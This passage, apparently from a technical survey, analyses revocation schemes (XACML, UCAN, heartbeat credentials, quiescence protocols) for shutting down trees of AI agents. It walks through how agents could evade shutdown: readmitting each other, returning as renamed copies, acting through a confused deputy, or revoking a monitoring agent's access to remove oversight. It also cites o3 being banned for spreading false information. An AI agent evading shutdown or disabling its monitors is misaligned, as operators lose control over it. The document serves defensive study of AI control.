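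Sadighi Firozabadi and Sergot could also encode dominance, but doing so raised questions that they left for future work. In Sadighi's summary, dominance concerns who may revoke a privilege. Only its creator may do so under the *simple* scheme, while under the dominance scheme those who created the authority at the start of a chain can still revoke privileges further down. This scheme is closer to grant dependency than to dominance in the 2001 sense.

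If A may revoke D's certificates as well as its own, A can void both A→C and D→C, and C loses the permission just as under a strong delete. A could not revoke B's certificates, because B's authority did not come from A. A strong delete finds the dependent grants in the central records, but here A has to know that D→C exists, and C can conceal that certificate until A has revoked A→C.

### Revocations that are valid only for some requests

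Sadighi's group considered encoding their form of delegation in XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), a standard language for access policies, but found this was not straightforward. The committee behind the standard later drafted its own delegation rules, which covered who may issue a policy but not who may revoke one. Rissanen and Seitz (2008) proposed a way to fill this gap in *Context Dependent Revocation in Delegated XACML*, which remained a technical report. Rissanen explains in a message to the committee, *A dynamic revocation model for XACML*, that the topic was difficult to present without repeating most of the delegation rules, and that they never got the paper ready for a workshop.

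An XACML policy describes people and resources by attributes, such as membership in a group. The system trusts some policies outright, and these serve as the source of authority. For any other policy, it must find a chain of supporting policies that ends in a trusted one. It does this at each access request, much like lazy enforcement in role-based systems. A revocation is a separate statement that names its issuer and the policy it revokes.

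Rissanen and Seitz wanted any current administrator to be able to revoke a policy that he could have issued himself, no matter who issued it. They did not want a former administrator to be able to revoke any policy, even one he had issued. They also rejected designs in which the policy itself specifies where to look for revocations, because this would leave the issuer in control of revocation.

In their example, Eve has issued a single policy that lets the engineering department use its resources, which include a printer and a web page. She needs separate authority for each:

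```
for the printer:   Eve's policy --> John's policy --> trusted printer policy
for the web page:  Eve's policy --> web admin's policy --> trusted web policy
```

Each arrow leads from a policy to the one that supports it. John is a printer administrator. Carol, another printer administrator, revokes Eve's policy, and then Bob, an engineer, asks to use the printer. At each arrow, the system checks whether the supporting policy would have given Carol the same authority as the person who relied on it:

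1. Eve's policy relies on John's, which gives authority to the engineering department's administrators. Carol is not one of them, so her revocation has no effect yet.
2. John's policy relies on the trusted printer policy, which gives authority to all printer administrators. This includes Carol, so her revocation is valid here and the search stops.
3. There is no other chain for the printer, so the system refuses Bob's request.

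If Bob asks for the web page instead, the search follows the other chain. Neither policy in that chain gives Carol any authority, so the system ignores her revocation and Bob gets access. Rissanen and Seitz call this *context dependency*, and knew of no other access control model that had it.

It is debatable whether this is a new dimension. The classification applies to one action on one object at a time. If Eve had issued separate policies for the printer and the web page, Carol would have had authority over only one of them, and there would have been no need to mention context. But a policy for a group of resources may cover thousands of them, including some that join the group later, so splitting it up in advance may not be practical. Rissanen and Seitz worry that administrators will find such revocations hard to understand.

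On the other dimensions, they describe their model as follows:

- It is global, because voiding a policy also removes the support it gave to others.
- It is weak, because a second policy granting the same permission is unaffected.
- It is not resilient, because a revocation applies to one particular policy and not to a new one with the same content.
- It is grant-independent, because people other than the issuer may revoke.

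An organization can still get the effect of a local revocation by removing an administrator from his group instead of revoking his policies. The policies he issued earlier stay valid because the model checks whether he belonged to the group when he issued them.

Carol's revocation affects Eve's policy indirectly, through John's, and allowing this makes the search NP-complete. Rissanen and Seitz sketch a proof based on 3-SAT, similar to Cramer and colleagues' proof for strong prohibitions. They expect real systems to omit indirect revocation, which keeps the search as easy as it was without revocations. Carol would then have to revoke John's policy, which she could have issued herself. That would stop Eve's policy from covering the printer, but it would also stop every other printer policy that depended on John's.

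### UCAN

*User Controlled Authorization Network (UCAN) Specification*, by Gozalishvili, Holmgren and colleagues, defines a present-day format for certificates of this kind. The specification is currently a release candidate for version 1.0. A UCAN delegation gives someone authority over a resource without giving them the owner's cryptographic keys. *Delegation technologies* (Karp, 2026) lists UCAN as an option for a task force on delegated authority for AI agents.

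Each UCAN delegation has an identifier computed from its contents, and a revocation is a signed message that names one such identifier. A principal may revoke any delegation in a chain that includes an earlier delegation of their own, as well as the delegations they issued themselves. However, the revocation counts only against chains that include the revoker as an issuer. If the eight grants in the graph were UCAN delegations, this would have the following results:

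| Revoker | Delegation revoked | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| A | D→F | F |
| A | A→D | D and F |
| A | A→C | nobody, because C still has D→C |
| A | A→C and D→C | C |
| D | C→E | nobody, because E has chains that avoid D |
| B | D→F | nobody, because B is not in F's chain |

In the first row, A removes F but leaves D alone, which A could not do with a delete. The path rule in RDM2000 left open whether D may revoke C→E when D is on only one of C's two chains. Under UCAN, D may, as the row for D shows, but E can still present the chain H→A→C→E. D can therefore withdraw D's own support for E without affecting A's.

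A single revocation from an outsider, like B's in the last row, is harmless, but someone could send enough of them to fill the resource's storage. The resource may therefore require revokers to attach a chain that includes them. People outside the chain can also be given the power to revoke. In one of the specification's examples, the owner, Alice, delegates it to Zelda, who has no other role.

UCAN revocation is thus grant-independent. It is also weak, as the row for A→C shows, although A can get the effect of a strong revocation by revoking D→C as well. Its propagation is global, because every chain through the void delegation fails. There is no local option, so to remove D but keep F, A would have to know about F and issue it a new delegation.

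Resilience is harder to place, because nobody can retract a revocation, even a mistaken one, but it is easy to get around. It counts as a delete revocation in the classification, because it applies only to one identifier, and a new delegation with the same permissions has a different one. After A revokes D→F, D can sign a new delegation to F a minute later. A would then have to revoke that one too, or revoke the delegation D holds.

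UCAN also has no temporary suspension. X.509, the standard for the certificates that websites use, allows a "hold" as well as permanent revocation. To suspend D's delegation in UCAN, A would have to revoke it and issue a new one with a start date in the future.

Readmitting someone may restore more than their own access. In one example, Bob has delegated to Carol and Carol to Dan. Alice mistakenly revokes Bob's delegation to Carol, then corrects the mistake by issuing Carol a new one directly. Carol's delegation to Dan was never revoked, so it should work again under Alice's new delegation. Cramer and Casini wanted deletes to work like this, with the same drawback that any other delegations Carol had issued would also work again.

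A version of context dependency also appears here. In another of the UCAN examples, Dan receives capabilities X and Y from Carol, and Y and Z from Bob, then delegates all three to Erin. If someone entitled to revoke Carol's delegation to Dan does so, Erin loses X but keeps Y and Z. The sample code is stricter than this explanation. It rejects a request if someone in the chain has revoked any delegation presented with it, so Erin would have to leave out Carol's delegation when requesting Y.

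### Getting the news to whoever checks

If a resource is on a single server, that server can also store its list of revocations. A UCAN revoker can then send the revocation to that server and get confirmation within a limited time, which is nearly as good as deleting a row from a table. If copies of the resource exist on many machines, there is no limit on how long this can take. UCAN's designers wanted it to keep working when parts of the network lose contact with each other, so a machine that has not received a revocation will go on accepting the delegation.

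Alternatively, access can fail when contact is lost. In *object-capability* systems in the style of the programming language E, the recipient reaches the resource through a proxy, and the grantor revokes access by shutting the proxy down. The grantor doesn't have to notify anyone, but a network failure also cuts off people whose permission is still valid.

A revocation can also reach a resource before the delegation it revokes, because someone who expects to lose a permission may hide the delegation until the last moment. The UCAN specification therefore recommends that resources accept revocations of delegations they have not seen yet. This helps only if the revoker knows the delegation's identifier. If D has secretly granted G access, A cannot identify that delegation and has to revoke the one D holds instead.

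Schrock (2026) argues in *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* that developers are defining signed authorizations for AI agents' actions faster than ways to retract them. The draft proposes a standard signed revocation statement that a recipient can verify offline. The statement can prove that a revocation is genuine, but a machine that has not received it may still accept the revoked authorization.

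For this reason, the UCAN specification treats revocation as a last resort and recommends delegations that are narrow and expire soon. Expiry needs no message, since even an offline machine can compare a date with its clock. Some systems for AI agents go further by using credentials that lapse unless someone keeps renewing them. A resource can also discard a revocation once the delegation would have expired anyway, which limits how many it must store. A short lifetime limits the damage when a revocation arrives late, but neither expiry nor revocation can undo what the recipient has already done, such as sending an email.

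## Which combination shuts down a tree of AI agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in which someone terminates a supervisor agent but the subagents it launched keep running, with nobody governing them. The framework, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, recommends that a supervisor signal its subagents to shut down when it does, that every agent have a time limit, and that the platform cap the number of subagents.

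The signal only works if the supervisor sends it, and a supervisor that has crashed or is misbehaving may not. A time limit takes effect on its own, but orphaned subagents run until it expires. A cap only limits the damage. Revocation works even if the subagents keep running, because the resources they want to use will refuse their requests.

Suppose that in the graph of eight grants, H is a human and A to F are AI agents. The permission could be access to a customer database that H owns.

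```
H -------> A ---> D ...> F
|          |      |
|          v      |
|          C <----+
|          |
|          v
+--> B --> E
```

### Five tests

A reliable shutdown should have five properties:

- It is *complete*: every agent that H intends to stop loses its authority.
- It is *lasting*: none of these agents regains authority unless H gives it back.
- It is *forcible*: it works without any agent's cooperation.
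- It is *selective*: agents doing unrelated work keep their authority.
- It is *reversible*: H can undo it.

Many existing stop buttons cannot force an agent to stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that cancellation is cooperative, meaning it relies on the recipient to comply, in both the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. A remote agent may acknowledge the request while some of the work continues. Killing the agent's process is not enough either, because the agent may already have passed its authority to a remote task or another agent.

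Deleting a grant is forcible if the resource checks the records itself. Reid and colleagues add that a revocation mid-task must interrupt the agent, so checking only at the start is not enough. The results below therefore assume that the database checks every request against up-to-date records, and they ignore delays and work already in progress. They are deductions from the schemes' definitions, not published findings.

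### Shutting down the whole tree

Suppose H wants all six agents to lose the permission. H has made only two grants, H→A and H→B, so the obvious plan is to revoke both.

Local revocation does not work. When H performs a weak local delete on A, the system deletes A's grants to C and D and issues replacements from H. When H does the same to B, the system replaces B's grant to E. This leaves six grants:

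```
H -------> D ...> F
|          |
|          v
+--------> C
|          |
|          v
+--------> E
```

A and B have lost the permission, but C, D, E and F still have it. H has reproduced the failure that Reid and colleagues describe, and is now also the direct grantor of three of the subagents. Strong local deletes give the same result, as do local revocations in the repaired framework, where bridges replace A and B.

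A local revocation takes access from at most one agent, so to shut down all six agents this way, H would need at least six revocations and would have to know about every agent.

With weak deletes, H may need more than six revocations. If H revokes C's permission before D's, C keeps it through D's grant. When H then revokes D's permission, the system replaces D→C with a new grant from H, and H has to revoke C's permission again. Meanwhile, any agent that still has the delegation right can grant the permission again to agents H has removed.

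A weak global delete on both A and B does shut down the whole tree:

1. Suppose some agent still had a rooted chain afterwards. The chain starts at H, so it must contain a grant from H to an agent, and that grant must include the delegation right.
2. The only such grants were H→A and H→B. The system has deleted both, and a global delete issues no replacements. Therefore no agent has a rooted chain, and only H has the delegation right.
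3. An agent without a rooted chain can have access only if someone with the delegation right has granted it. Only H has that right, and H has made no other grants. Therefore no agent has access.
4. A new grant is valid only if the grantor has the delegation right. The next valid grant must therefore come from H.

The last step makes the shutdown last, even though other principals can normally grant a permission again after a delete. The agents can create new agents and grant them the permission, or grant it to each other in a circle, but none of these grants will be valid.

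The proof holds for a graph of any shape, provided H deletes every grant H has made on the object, including access-only grants. H does not need to know what the agents did with the permission. If D has secretly given another agent access, that agent loses it too.

H can also perform the two deletes at different times. If B readmits A between them, A's new permission will depend on B, so the second delete will remove it.

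Dominance makes no difference to who loses access. A strong delete targets other grants that could keep an agent authorized, but here none are left. Resilience makes no difference either, because a prohibition protects against later grants, which no agent can make.

| H's revocation of A and B | Agents that keep access | Can an agent readmit others? | How H reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or strong local delete | C, D, E, F | yes | grants A and B the permission again |
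| Weak or strong global delete | none | no | grants A and B the permission again, and they readmit the others |
| Weak global negative | none | no | withdraws two prohibitions, and all eight grants work again |
| Strong global negative | none | no | withdraws the prohibitions, including any that the system added |

Resilience does affect how much comes back when H reverses the shutdown. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models two ways of treating the grants of an agent that has lost its authority. The *cascading* rule removes them, while the *persistent-edge* rule keeps them on record, so they can work again once someone readmits the agent. The first resembles a global delete and the second a global negative.

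The prohibition is more convenient for planned maintenance but risky after an incident, because withdrawing only the prohibition against A would bring back five of the six agents: A, C, D, F and, through C, E. If H has used deletes instead, H can readmit A without the delegation right and watch what A does before readmitting any other agent.

With certificates, nobody can stop A from signing a grant to a new agent while A is shut down. The grant has no effect at first, but the resource may accept it if H later readmits A under the same key. H can avoid this by readmitting A under a new key.

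### Stopping A's branch

Now suppose only A is misbehaving. H wants to stop A, together with C, D and F, which got the permission through A. B should carry on, and so should E, which B has also authorized.

E is a *shared agent*, which means it holds grants from more than one parent. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a specialist agent admitted by several orchestrators, the agents that hand out work. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) instead assumes that each subagent has exactly one parent, on the grounds that sessions don't share information. Under this assumption, E could not be shared, and stopping A's branch would be much simpler.

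A weak global delete on A is complete and selective: A, C, D and F lose the permission, while E keeps it through H→B→E. But the deletion isn't lasting, because B can grant A the permission again. E can too, because B's grant to E includes the delegation right.

A strong global delete is worse. On the broad reading adopted earlier, it also removes B's grant to E, so E loses access even though H had no complaint about E or B. The delete doesn't last either, since B can readmit both A and E.

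H might also have a reason to stop E. Cai and colleagues warn that a subagent can inherit malicious instructions through its parent's memory, and if C has corrupted E, B's approval is no reason to trust E. But grants don't reliably show which agents C has influenced. C could have corrupted B through a message without granting it anything, and a strong global delete on A would not affect B. If H suspects that the corruption has spread, shutting down the whole tree is safer.

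The repaired framework does better with a strong global resilient revocation. H's prohibition blocks every chain in which H comes before A. Since every chain starts at H, nobody can readmit A. A strong revocation by the owner therefore reaches as far as an overriding one. E keeps access because its chain through B does not include A.

However, the prohibition names only A, so B can still authorize C, D or F. If B gives D the delegation right, D's old grants work again, as they would after a weak global negative revocation, and C and F regain access.

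H can issue separate prohibitions against C, D and F, and can block other agents in advance with what Cramer and Casini call a denial. But each prohibition has to name its target, so H cannot prohibit an agent that does not exist yet. B could create a new agent, G, and authorize it to do whatever A was doing.

The table compares the options. All of them stop A, C, D and F and leave B with access.

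| H's action | E's access | Agents that B can authorize afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weak global delete on A | kept | A, C, D, F and new agents |
| Weak global negative on A | kept | the same, and readmitting A can also restore C, D and F |
| Strong global delete on A | lost | A, C, D, E, F and new agents |
| Strong global resilient revocation of A, repaired framework | kept | C, D, F and new agents |
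| Strong global resilient revocations of A, C, D and F, repaired framework | kept | new agents |
| Weak global delete on A, with B and E reduced to access only | kept | none |

### Replacement agents

G counts against the shutdown, even though it has done nothing wrong and B may need it for unrelated work, because it could be a copy of A with the same model, instructions and memory. Restarting a program under a new name takes seconds, so an agent that has lost a permission can return as somebody else much more easily than a human can.

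Whether a prohibition against A covers a restarted copy of A therefore depends on how the system identifies agents. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each instance of an agent its own identifier, even if the instances are otherwise identical, so that actions can be traced. A prohibition against A would then not cover the restarted copy. An identifier shared by all copies would extend the prohibition to it, but H could not stop one copy without stopping the rest.

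As long as a surviving agent has the delegation right and can create new agents, no list of prohibitions will be long enough. The last option in the table solves this by taking the delegation right away from the survivors:

1. H grants E access without the delegation right.
2. H performs a weak global delete on A.
3. H performs a weak global delete on B.
4. H grants B access without the delegation right.

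Only two grants remain, H→B and H→E, and neither includes the delegation right. As with the whole tree, only H can make a valid grant, so neither the stopped agents nor any new ones can get the permission from another agent. B briefly loses access between the last two steps unless the system carries them out together. H can reverse the shutdown by restoring the original grants to A and B, but the agents would have to make the other six again.

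The repaired framework can avoid the interruption because access and the delegation right are separate permissions in it. H can withdraw only B's delegation right, using a local revocation so that a bridge continues to support E, and then withdraw E's delegation right too.

This combination passes all five tests if B and E can finish their work alone. If they need to pass the permission to their own subagents, H has to choose between a selective shutdown and a lasting one. H could approve each new grant, but a busy tree of agents might send more requests than a person can properly consider.

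Even then, A may be able to act through B or E. Reid and colleagues describe the *confused deputy* failure, in which an agent without a permission asks one that has it to act on its behalf. They consider language-model agents especially susceptible because developers generally don't train the models to question whether an instruction comes from someone with the authority to give it. If A asks E to export the customer records, the database receives a valid request from E. To prevent this, E has to check who is behind each request, or H has to cut off communication between A and E. A whole-tree shutdown removes the problem because no agent has the permission anymore.

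Stopping a branch selectively also requires better records than stopping everything. The records must show individual grants, not just who currently has access or who can reach whom through chains of grants. If the grant A→C had never existed, A could still reach C through D, and all six agents would have the same access. But if A then revoked D's permission with a weak global delete, C would lose access, whereas in the original graph C keeps it.

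Choi and colleagues prove that such cases are common in a model where everyone with access may also delegate. For N agents, there are at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) authorization states (32,768 for six agents) that agree completely on who can reach whom but give different results after some later sequence of actions. A system that discards the individual grants to save space cannot always work out which agents a revocation should spare.

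### Stopping F alone

H may want to stop a single agent deep in the tree. For example, F may be deleting records it should only read, while D, which authorized F, is doing useful work.

Under grant-dependent revocation, H can ask D to withdraw the grant D→F, but the shutdown then depends on D's cooperation. Otherwise H has to perform a global delete on A, which also stops A, C and D.

H can use local deletes to stop F indirectly. A local delete on A makes H the grantor of D's permission, and a second one on D makes H the grantor of F's, which H can then revoke directly. A and D lose their own permissions in the process, so H has to readmit them afterwards, which is a lot of disruption to stop one agent.

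With grant-independent revocation, H can delete D→F without D's help. But D can then grant F the permission again, so H may prefer a strong resilient revocation of F, which also blocks later grants. Neither revocation stops D from authorizing a new agent to do the same job. If D seems likely to do this, H also has to withdraw D's right to delegate.

Cai and colleagues propose a similar rule for terminating agents. By default, an agent with the right to terminate others may stop only its direct children, except that the agent at the root may stop anybody. If H were at the root, H could stop F without D's help. A could not, even though A authorized D. (The published explanation says that a parent may stop "any of their descendants", but the formula allows this only for the root.)

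The root in their model is the main agent, not a person. If H can stop F only by instructing the main agent, the shutdown depends on that agent's cooperation. H therefore needs a separate right to stop any agent, including the main one.

### Giving agents the right to revoke

If agents can stop each other, one of them could stop F when it starts deleting records while H is asleep. But a broad right to revoke is dangerous if the agent that holds it is misbehaving. Cai and colleagues found that a subagent in a widely used agent framework could terminate a sibling, which their rule is supposed to prevent.

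Suppose any agent with the delegation right could revoke any grant. C could then perform a weak global delete on B by removing H's grant to B. B would lose access, and E would keep it only through C, so C would have removed a rival and gained control over E, which they had shared. If B's job was to monitor C, nobody would be left to report the revocation.

The path rule is much safer. It allows A to revoke D→F because A comes earlier in F's only chain, but it doesn't allow C to revoke B's permission. It also gives A very little new power to do harm, since A could already stop F together with D.

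In the repaired framework, H could give a monitoring agent, B, the overriding right, which works outside B's own branch. But if B bans A and H later shuts B down by withdrawing that right globally, the ban lapses and A is readmitted.

A local revocation would keep the ban in force, but H would probably do better to confirm important bans personally, because a prohibition from H does not depend on an agent's authority. An agent could then stop another in an emergency, and H could decide later whether to make the ban permanent.

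### Tools with different owners

An agent usually uses several resources. Agent A might read a customer database, send emails and make payments. Since rights over different objects do not interact, H has to repeat the shutdown for each object. The whole-tree proof applies to every object that H owns.

Some objects matter more than others. For example, an agent that loses access to the service that runs its language model can no longer decide what to do next. If H owns this service, H would stop even agents whose other permissions H has forgotten about by cutting off access to it. But programs that an agent has already started may keep running, and an agent might have access to another model elsewhere.

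The proof fails when somebody else owns the object. Suppose a company, K, owns the payment service and has given the delegation right to both H and another customer, J. H has authorized A and B, and J has authorized E:

```
K ---> H ---> A
|      |
|      +----> B ---> E
|                    ^
+----> J ------------+
```

If H performs global deletes on A and B, both lose access to the service, but E keeps it through K→J→E. If J's grant to E includes the delegation right, E can also readmit A and B. A strong prohibition from H would not stop E, because it blocks only chains that include H. H can therefore shut down only agents that depend on it, and E does not.

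K can stop all the agents by deleting its grants to H and J, but this also stops J's unrelated work. When agents from different organizations share an environment, no single organization controls the whole system, according to Reid and colleagues. An owner can also enforce a ban only on what it owns. The operators of the Village, a shared platform, banned the model o3 after it had spread false information for months, but the ban did not apply on other platforms.

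Zhu and Wang consider a remote worker that has authority from two sources, one of which withdraws its support. Shutting down the worker would interrupt valid work for the remaining source, but leaving it alone could allow it to finish the withdrawn source's tasks under the remaining source's authority. They propose recording which authority each piece of work relies on. Work that relied on the withdrawn authority may continue only if the system checks that the remaining authority is sufficient and explicitly switches the work over to it.

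They represent the possible support for a piece of work as a family of sets, each of which contains the minimum authority needed. Write h for authority from H and k for authority from K, treated as two separate sources:

| Support for the work | Meaning | After H withdraws h |
|---|---|---|
| {{h}, {k}} | either authority is sufficient | the work may continue if the system switches it to k |
| {{h, k}} | the work needs both | the work must stop |

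An agent needs permission from both H and K to send customer records from H's database through K's email service. H can stop these emails by revoking the agent's access to the database, though the agent may still send other emails.

H could use this to control tools that other people own. If an agent needed a separate permission from H for every payment, as well as K's permission to use the payment service, H would be the source of authority for the first. Two global deletes would then stop all payments by agents that got H's permission through A or B, whatever K had granted them.

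K could check for H's permission itself, or H could send all payments through a gateway that H owns. If H uses a gateway, K should give its credentials to the gateway and not to the agents. Otherwise an agent like E, which has its own permission from J, could bypass the gateway.

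## What agent revocation systems of 2026 add

The shutdown tests assumed that every resource checks each request against up-to-date records, and they ignored delays and unfinished work. Agent systems often don't meet these conditions. Agents from several companies may have no common database, a resource may lose contact with whoever publishes revocations, and an agent may have handed a job to another service before losing its authority. Several proposals from 2026 deal with these problems. The examples use the same graph as before:

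```
H -------> A ---> D ...> F
|          |      |
|          v      |
|          C <----+
|          |
|          v
+--> B --> E
```

### Revoking one grant when agents have several parents

According to *VERA*, the revocation tools in agent frameworks often work as if the grants formed a tree. When someone revokes a grant, a *tree cascade* removes the recipient and every agent below it, including agents that have another parent. The paper instead defines the correct result by comparing who has authority before and after the revocation:

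T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the graph, e is the revoked grant, and reach(G) is the set of agents connected to the source of authority by a chain of grants. The backslash means "without". T therefore contains the agents that had such a chain before the revocation but not after it.

| Grant revoked | Agents that should lose authority | Agents that a tree cascade removes |
|---|---|---|
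| A→C | none | C, E |
| A→D | D, F | C, D, E, F |
| H→A | A, C, D, F | A, C, D, E, F |

The middle column shows the result of a weak global delete, an existing policy. The paper adds a way for separate organizations to apply that policy and check the result.

When A revokes the grant A→C, the policy lets C keep its grant from D, as any weak revocation would. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the system as preserving shared agents that still have an independent path. But the formula accepts any surviving path, including the one through D, which is not independent of A.

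Revoking several grants at once can go wrong even if the system handles each revocation correctly on its own. Suppose A revokes A→C while D revokes D→C. If the system checks each revocation against the original graph, it finds both times that C still has another grant, so C keeps its permission even though both grants are gone. The system has to delete both grants before it checks who still has a chain of grants.

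To measure how often this matters, the researchers generated random graphs and sampled 39,991 batches of two to four grants to the same agent. Adding up the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of batches. This rate is a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in real revocations, because the researchers chose batches in which it was likely to arise.

Cascades can also remove too few agents. Suppose one company runs A to E and another runs F. If A revokes D's permission and the first company's system searches only that company's agents, it removes D but misses F.

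To let a resource check the result without asking a central service, the grantor's organization signs each grant, and the recipient's organization signs a complete list of the grants that the recipient has accepted. There is also a signed roster of everyone who had authority before the revocation. If H revokes H→A, the resource can check that A, C, D and F are the right agents to remove as follows:

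1. B and E, the surviving agents, each have an intact chain (H→B and H→B→E).
2. A, C, D and F each have a complete list of accepted grants, and every grant on these lists that is still in force comes from another agent in this group.
3. The two groups have no members in common, and together with H they match the roster.

The second check works because any chain from H to one of the removed agents must enter the group from outside. Someone who also wanted to remove E could leave B→E out of the evidence, but E's signed list would reveal the omission. An organization that signs a false list can still defeat the check.

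The main experiment ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, 20 times each. In 320 revocations where the recipient had another parent, the formula preserved the recipient every time and the tree cascade never did. Because the definitions allow no other result, this confirms that the software follows them. The 320 cases appear to be 16 distinct cases, each repeated 20 times.

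Better evidence that shared agents matter comes from 28 third-party LangGraph applications. The researchers extracted 47 graphs from the code, and 31 of them contained a node with more than one parent. They could replay only the 18 graphs without cycles, where a tree cascade gave the wrong result for 54.9% of the connections. However, these graphs show how the programs route work and don't record any actual revocations.

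For 2,000 agents, the prototype took about 2 milliseconds to find the right agents to remove and about half a second to check the signatures. A resource does this once per revocation, not at every request. But the resource must first receive the revocation, and the paper leaves delivery to other systems.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a way to revoke authority without having to deliver a revocation message to the resource. Each parent regularly confirms its children's authority by issuing a signed message called a *heartbeat*, and a child must include a recent one in every request. The resource checks the heartbeat with its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. To revoke the children's authority, an operator stops the parent's heartbeats.

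The children can continue for a short time, because the resource still accepts the last heartbeat. The paper gives this bound:

W_z ≤ W_max + Δh + ε

W_z is the *zombie window*, which is how long a child can still act after its parent has been shut down. W_max is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δh is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the resource's.

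With W_max = 30 seconds, Δh = 10 seconds and ε = 1 second, the bound is 41 seconds. Suppose A issues a heartbeat at 12:00:00 and H stops A immediately afterwards. The resource measures a heartbeat's age in whole ten-second intervals and accepts heartbeats from the current interval and the previous three. It therefore accepts A's last heartbeat until 12:00:40, or until 12:00:41 if its clock is a second slow. If H had stopped A just before the next heartbeat was due, the window would have been about ten seconds shorter.

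Some changes make it less likely that the resource rejects legitimate agents, but they also lengthen the window:

| Setting | Longest window |
|---|---|
| The values above | 41 seconds |
| A grace period of two more intervals | 61 seconds |
| A hands out heartbeats for the next three intervals in advance | 71 seconds |
| The resource's clock is 30 seconds slow | 70 seconds |

The figure for advance heartbeats follows from the resource's rule. A's last heartbeat would be for the interval starting at 12:00:30, so its children could use it until 12:01:10, plus a second for the clock. Deochake argues that advance heartbeats don't weaken safety because the operator can replace A's heartbeat key. But the new key would have to reach the resource, which brings back the delivery problem.

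The drawback of a short window is that a network failure can have the same effect as a shutdown. If heartbeats don't arrive for 40 seconds, every child stops working, including those that H wants to keep. Occasional losses matter less. In a simulation that dropped 10% of heartbeats at random, the resource wrongly rejected 0.15% of requests.

### How well heartbeats stop a swarm

In the basic timing tests, the windows were within the limits. With ten-second heartbeats, the measured window was 39.2 seconds, and the limit is 40 when the clocks agree. In a three-level hierarchy with shorter intervals, however, the grandchild lost access after 8.16 seconds, which exceeds the stated limit of 8, though the paper counts this as a pass. The time between checks might explain the difference.

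Deochake also tested agents that used the language model GPT-4o-mini. After the orchestrator stopped, five workers made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. With ordinary one-hour access tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of the hour. In another test, a worker told to ignore authentication errors and keep going tried ten more calls, and the resource rejected them all.

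The paper's claim of a 90-fold improvement compares a 40-second window with a one-hour token that nobody revokes early. Compared with a certificate that lasts five minutes, the window is only 7.5 times shorter. The bound also starts when the operator acts, so if H takes ten minutes to notice a problem, the agents may have 10 minutes and 41 seconds in total.

A time limit does not directly limit the damage. The five workers made about four calls a second, so a 40-second window would allow about 160 calls. *VERA* proposes budgeting for delay by multiplying an agent's rate of operations by the time it may rely on old information. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) tests a direct limit on the number of operations. In a simulated payment system with a chain of three agents, each delegated right was limited to 60 operations, and none exceeded the limit in ten runs. The limit applied to each right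 separately, so three agents could still have performed up to 180 operations in total.

The published procedure checks only the immediate parent's heartbeat, so if H stops A, D could keep issuing heartbeats and F's requests would still pass. To prevent this, the resource has to check a heartbeat from every level above F. The tested software presumably did something like this, because stopping the root of a four-level hierarchy removed access from all 48 other agents within 16 seconds.

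The printed procedure also rejects old heartbeats but not ones dated in the future. A parent can announce a shutdown with a special heartbeat that has the largest possible interval number, and under the printed rule a child could use that heartbeat indefinitely. The tests rejected future heartbeats, so the mistake is probably only in the printed version.

Stopping one child is less reliable than stopping all of them. A can withhold heartbeats from D while still sending them to C. But the heartbeats would not be specific to each child, so C could forward one to D, and D's requests would pass every published check. A could prevent this by signing a separate heartbeat for each child, which would take more work in a large swarm.

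The guarantee also depends on control of the signing key. A misbehaving parent that is still running can keep its children authorized. If an attacker has copied the key, stopping A has no effect until the resource starts rejecting that key. Deochake therefore assumes the key is in secure hardware. The experiments ran on a single workstation with simulated network delays, so they don't show how heartbeats perform across real data centres.

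### Work that agents have already handed on

Even a resource that receives every revocation immediately may have accepted work before the revocation. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that puts a message in a queue and reserves something with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's process exit. All of this succeeds, but another worker later picks up the message and completes the reservation.

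They argue that cascading a revocation to all descendants removes both too much and too little. Suppose H has given A's and B's branches separate authority and wants to retire A's. D, in A's branch, has already scheduled a payment for tomorrow. A cascade from A removes E, although B also authorized E. It doesn't stop the payment, because the delegation tree contains only agents.

The objection about E applies to tree cascades but not to a weak global delete, which would leave B's grant in place. The objection about the payment applies to all eight schemes from 2001, because they change who may make requests but do not affect requests that the payment service has already accepted.

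If E is to finish A's work under B's authority, the explicit switch described earlier may not change or widen the remaining task.

Zhu and Wang call their goal *root-scoped quiescence*. It means that authority from one source can no longer cause anything new, and that the system has accounted for everything still open when the shutdown began. Agents can continue to work under other authority. The shutdown has five steps:

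1. The system permanently retires the current version of the authority. This is the *cut*, after which nobody can issue new grants under that version.
2. Each resource installs a *fence*, after which it refuses requests that rely on the retired version.
3. Each resource accounts for the work it accepted before the fence. Any unfinished work must end or switch to other authority.
4. The system matches every message between services with a record of what happened to it.
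5. A verifier combines the evidence and decides whether the shutdown is complete.

The cut and the fence are separate because notice of the shutdown reaches resources at different times. Suppose H makes the cut at 12:00:00 and the email service installs its fence at 12:00:03. If D makes a request at 12:00:02 to send an email, it can still succeed, but the service must produce a receipt for it. The same request made at 12:00:04 would fail.

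The fourth step deals with messages in transit. Just after a queue sends a message, it may correctly report that it is empty while the payment service reports that it has received nothing. Each message has its own identifier, and the records must show that the recipient accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired. Comparing the number of messages sent and received is not enough, because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out.

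The verifier returns *not quiescent* if there is evidence of remaining work, *indeterminate* if evidence is missing, and *quiescent* otherwise. Waiting longer does not change an *indeterminate* result to *quiescent* if the evidence is still missing. Some services may never provide enough evidence, because a service that hides its pending jobs looks the same from outside whether or not it has any.

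Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never wrongly declares a shutdown complete, provided that the system knows every relevant service and every effect has to pass a fence. Their prototype matched the expected outcome in all 17 test cases. The most useful ones compare how the system treated an action that a worker had scheduled before the shutdown:

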